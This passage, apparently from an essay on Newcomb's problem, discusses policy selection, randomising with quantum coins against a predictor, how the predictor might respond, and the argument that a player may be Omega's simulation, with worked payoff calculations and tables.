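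In the second version, the player's search is finite and Omega can follow all of it. The player cannot work through all of Omega's search, but it can prove that Omega will predict one-boxing if and only if the player takes one box. The player therefore finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and no proof of a higher payoff.

A comment on the post suggests that two-boxing may be right in the first version, because the player cannot prove from its own axioms that Omega's are consistent, and so has no proof that Omega's forecast will match its choice. The commenter still finds it worrying that the player proves one-boxing would earn $0 and cannot prove it would earn $1,000,000.

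One remedy is to choose a policy before computing the forecast. The player compares "take one box whatever the forecast is" with "compute the forecast and then choose the best reply". Omega would fill the box for the first policy and leave it empty for the second, so the first earns $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. LessWrong's index of posts on the problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, includes abramdemski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

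The player has to settle on its policy early enough for Omega to predict it. A program could learn to do this by practising on smaller problems of the same kind, and find that it often gets better results when it decides before thinking further. If the program plays repeatedly, it may detect that the opaque box is full only in rounds when it has avoided long calculations and taken one box.

The player must also keep to the policy after the forecast, when the incentive to take one box has gone. Robin Hanson points out this difficulty in a comment on Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*.

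jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, is not convinced that a decision problem is fair if others in it have access to the agent's source code. The objection has some force here, because the stronger program loses the million through an ability that would help it in most games. A defender can answer that Omega doesn't penalise computing power as such, because any program, however powerful, gets the million if Omega can tell that it will take one box.

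### Letting chance choose

A player can also prevent Omega from predicting the choice by leaving it to chance. *Cheating Omega*, a forum post, describes a player who commits to tossing two quantum coins after Omega has filled the boxes. The player takes both boxes if both coins land tails, and one box otherwise. Omega has never been wrong about anyone, but nobody can predict the coins, so Omega can only forecast the more likely choice, which is one-boxing, with a probability of 75%.

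The opaque box is therefore always full. The player leaves with $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 the fourth time, an average of $1,000,250. More generally, a player who takes both boxes with probability t, where t is below one half, averages

$1,000,000 + t × $1,000.

The average approaches $1,000,500 as t approaches one half. It can't go further, because Omega would then forecast two-boxing.

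The method works in the same way if Omega makes mistakes. Suppose it identifies the likelier choice and then reverses its forecast at random 10% of the time. The opaque box is full 90% of the time, so the player with two coins averages

0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,000 = $900,250.

Always taking one box would average $900,000. Omega's accuracy about this player falls to

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%.

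The player has made Omega wrong three times as often but has gained only $250. *Cheating Omega* finds the same gain whether Omega reverses 1% or 49.9% of its forecasts. If many players did this, Omega's record would get worse, and later players would have less reason to take one box.

The plan also requires self-control. Neal describes a population in which half the players take one box 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee their random choices is right 80% of the time. A player who has decided on 80% can work out that the box is full, and still knows this when the random device selects one-boxing. The player would then gain $1,000 by ignoring the device and taking both boxes, but if the predictor could foresee that, it would leave the box empty.

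### How Omega might answer a coin-tosser

Nozick ruled out this strategy from the start by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that a player will randomise. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* attributes the rule to Newcomb. Under this rule, the player with two coins would win $1,000 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $250.

Neal considers the rule unmotivated. People often randomise in games, and he thinks leaving the box empty for anyone who used logarithms while deliberating would be just as odd. He would allow randomising, but he thinks players in the standard problem have no reason to do it, since the usual arguments favour taking either one box or both.

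A commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed a milder rule, in which Omega fills the box only for players whose probability of one-boxing is above 99.95%. The most a player could gain by randomising would then be just under 50 cents.

Aaronson's predictor deals with randomising without singling it out. Like the predictor that Bell and colleagues studied, it fills the opaque box with the same probability, p, with which the player will take one box. The player's average payoff is then

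p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

which is highest when p is 1. Neal observes that the two theories still disagree here, with evidential decision theory recommending p = 1 and causal decision theory p = 0. But the predictor may be right only half the time, which is what happens when p is one half.

Omega might also be able to predict how the coins will land. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes 20,000 times and has often chosen as randomly as he could at the last moment, yet the predictor has been right every time. A player who tosses two coins against such a predictor gets the million only when the coins select one box.

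The table compares these predictors when a player takes both boxes a quarter of the time.

| How the predictor responds | Average payoff | Average for always taking one box | Accuracy about the coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the likelier choice | $1,000,250 | $1,000,000 | 75% |
| Does the same, then errs 10% of the time | $900,250 | $900,000 | 70% |
| Fills the box with probability p | $750,250 | $1,000,000 | 62.5% |
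| Foresees the coins | $750,250 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | $250 | $1,000,000 | 25%, if an empty box counts as forecasting two-boxing |

Tossing coins to decide is a poor bet unless the player is nearly certain which predictor they face. Always taking both boxes is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a full box by less than 0.1 percentage points. For a player who takes both a quarter of the time, the limit is 0.025 points. If the predictor is otherwise perfect, a one in 4,000 chance that it applies Nozick's rule would cancel the expected gain.

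*Cheating Omega* also describes an Omega that cannot predict. It chooses each forecast by a quantum coin toss and destroys the universe whenever it is wrong. Any survivor who examines its record will find no errors. Among the outcomes in which the player with two coins survives, the average payoff is again $750,250.

### The player who may be a simulation

Neal argues that a predictor cannot reach 99.99% accuracy by sorting people into categories. A player's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, Omega would have to measure the player's brain in detail and simulate both their thoughts and the room where they will deliberate.

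Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion with an example. A player standing in front of the boxes remembers an annoying counsellor at a summer camp, counts the letters in three phrases from the memory and decides to take one box because the total is odd. Anyone who can reliably predict that choice must be able to predict almost anything else about the player. Aaronson therefore regards the simulation as another instance of the player. Both have the same thoughts, so neither can tell which one it is.

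The player might be the simulation. If so, taking one box causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The table shows what the real person receives.

| | Player is real, simulation took one box | Player is real, simulation took both | Player is simulated, real person takes one box | Player is simulated, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
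| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box loses $1,000 if the player is real and gains $1,000,000 if the player is the simulation. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the causal expected gain from one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This holds however accurate the simulation is. The evidential gain is $999,000 times the accuracy, so both theories recommend taking one box. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes a similar case for one-boxing and also gives the player a 50% chance of being the simulation.

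Neal concludes that the intuitive appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor does not support evidential over causal decision theory. If a predictor can be that accurate only through simulation, a causal theorist should also take one box. Neal still recommends taking both boxes against a less accurate predictor that predicts from categories.

Neal's argument assumes that the simulated player cares how much the real one receives. If the simulated player did not care, it would have no stake in the result, and the two theories would still disagree. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and may be that person.

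It also assumes that a detailed simulation would be conscious. If it were not, a conscious player would know they were real, and Neal would treat the simulation like a forecast based on categories. Some philosophers have described prediction by simulation without noticing that the player might be the simulation. David Lewis, for example, wrote in 1979 that the ideal way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in the same situation.

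Commenters on Aaronson's post doubted that a predictor would need such a complete simulation. The predictor only has to forecast one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor might only need to check whether the player had read it and agreed. A player who suspected this would have much less reason to think they were simulated.

A good enough simulation of a human player may be impossible. Quantum physics rules out copying someone's physical state exactly, and Neal expects that even a very detailed simulation would choose differently from some of the people it copied. A program on a digital computer would be easier to predict, because Omega could copy it and run the copy on a faster machine. Neal treats that as a separate problem, since the right choice for a program may not be the right choice for a person.

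### Several simulations and a small gain

Omega might deal with unreliable simulations by running three and predicting the majority choice. Neal shows that players who know Omega uses this method should randomise, if Omega cannot predict the random outcome.

Suppose the real player and all three simulations each take one box with probability p. The opaque box is full if at least two simulations take one box, which has a probability of

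q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real player's average payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. It is highest when p is about 0.99983, so the real player and each simulation should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real player then gains about 17 cents on average from the transparent box. Occasionally two simulations take both boxes in the same game, which leaves the other box empty. This loses about half of that gain on average, so the net gain is about 8 cents.

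With only one simulation, randomising would lose money, because the real player would lose the million whenever the simulation took both boxes. With three, one simulation can take both boxes without changing the forecast.

The same probability also looks best to a player who doesn't know which of the four they are. There is a one-in-four chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. There is a three-in-four chance of being simulated, in which case the choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. The two effects balance when

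(1/4) × $1,000 = (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000,

which gives the same value of p. Neal takes this as evidence against the idea that the real and simulated players are a single person who must always make the same choice.

The player could gain more if Omega ran more simulations, because Omega would come closer to predicting the likelier choice every time. With 101 simulations, a player who took both boxes a quarter of the time would find the opaque box empty less than once in a million games and would average about $1,000,250, as in *Cheating Omega*.
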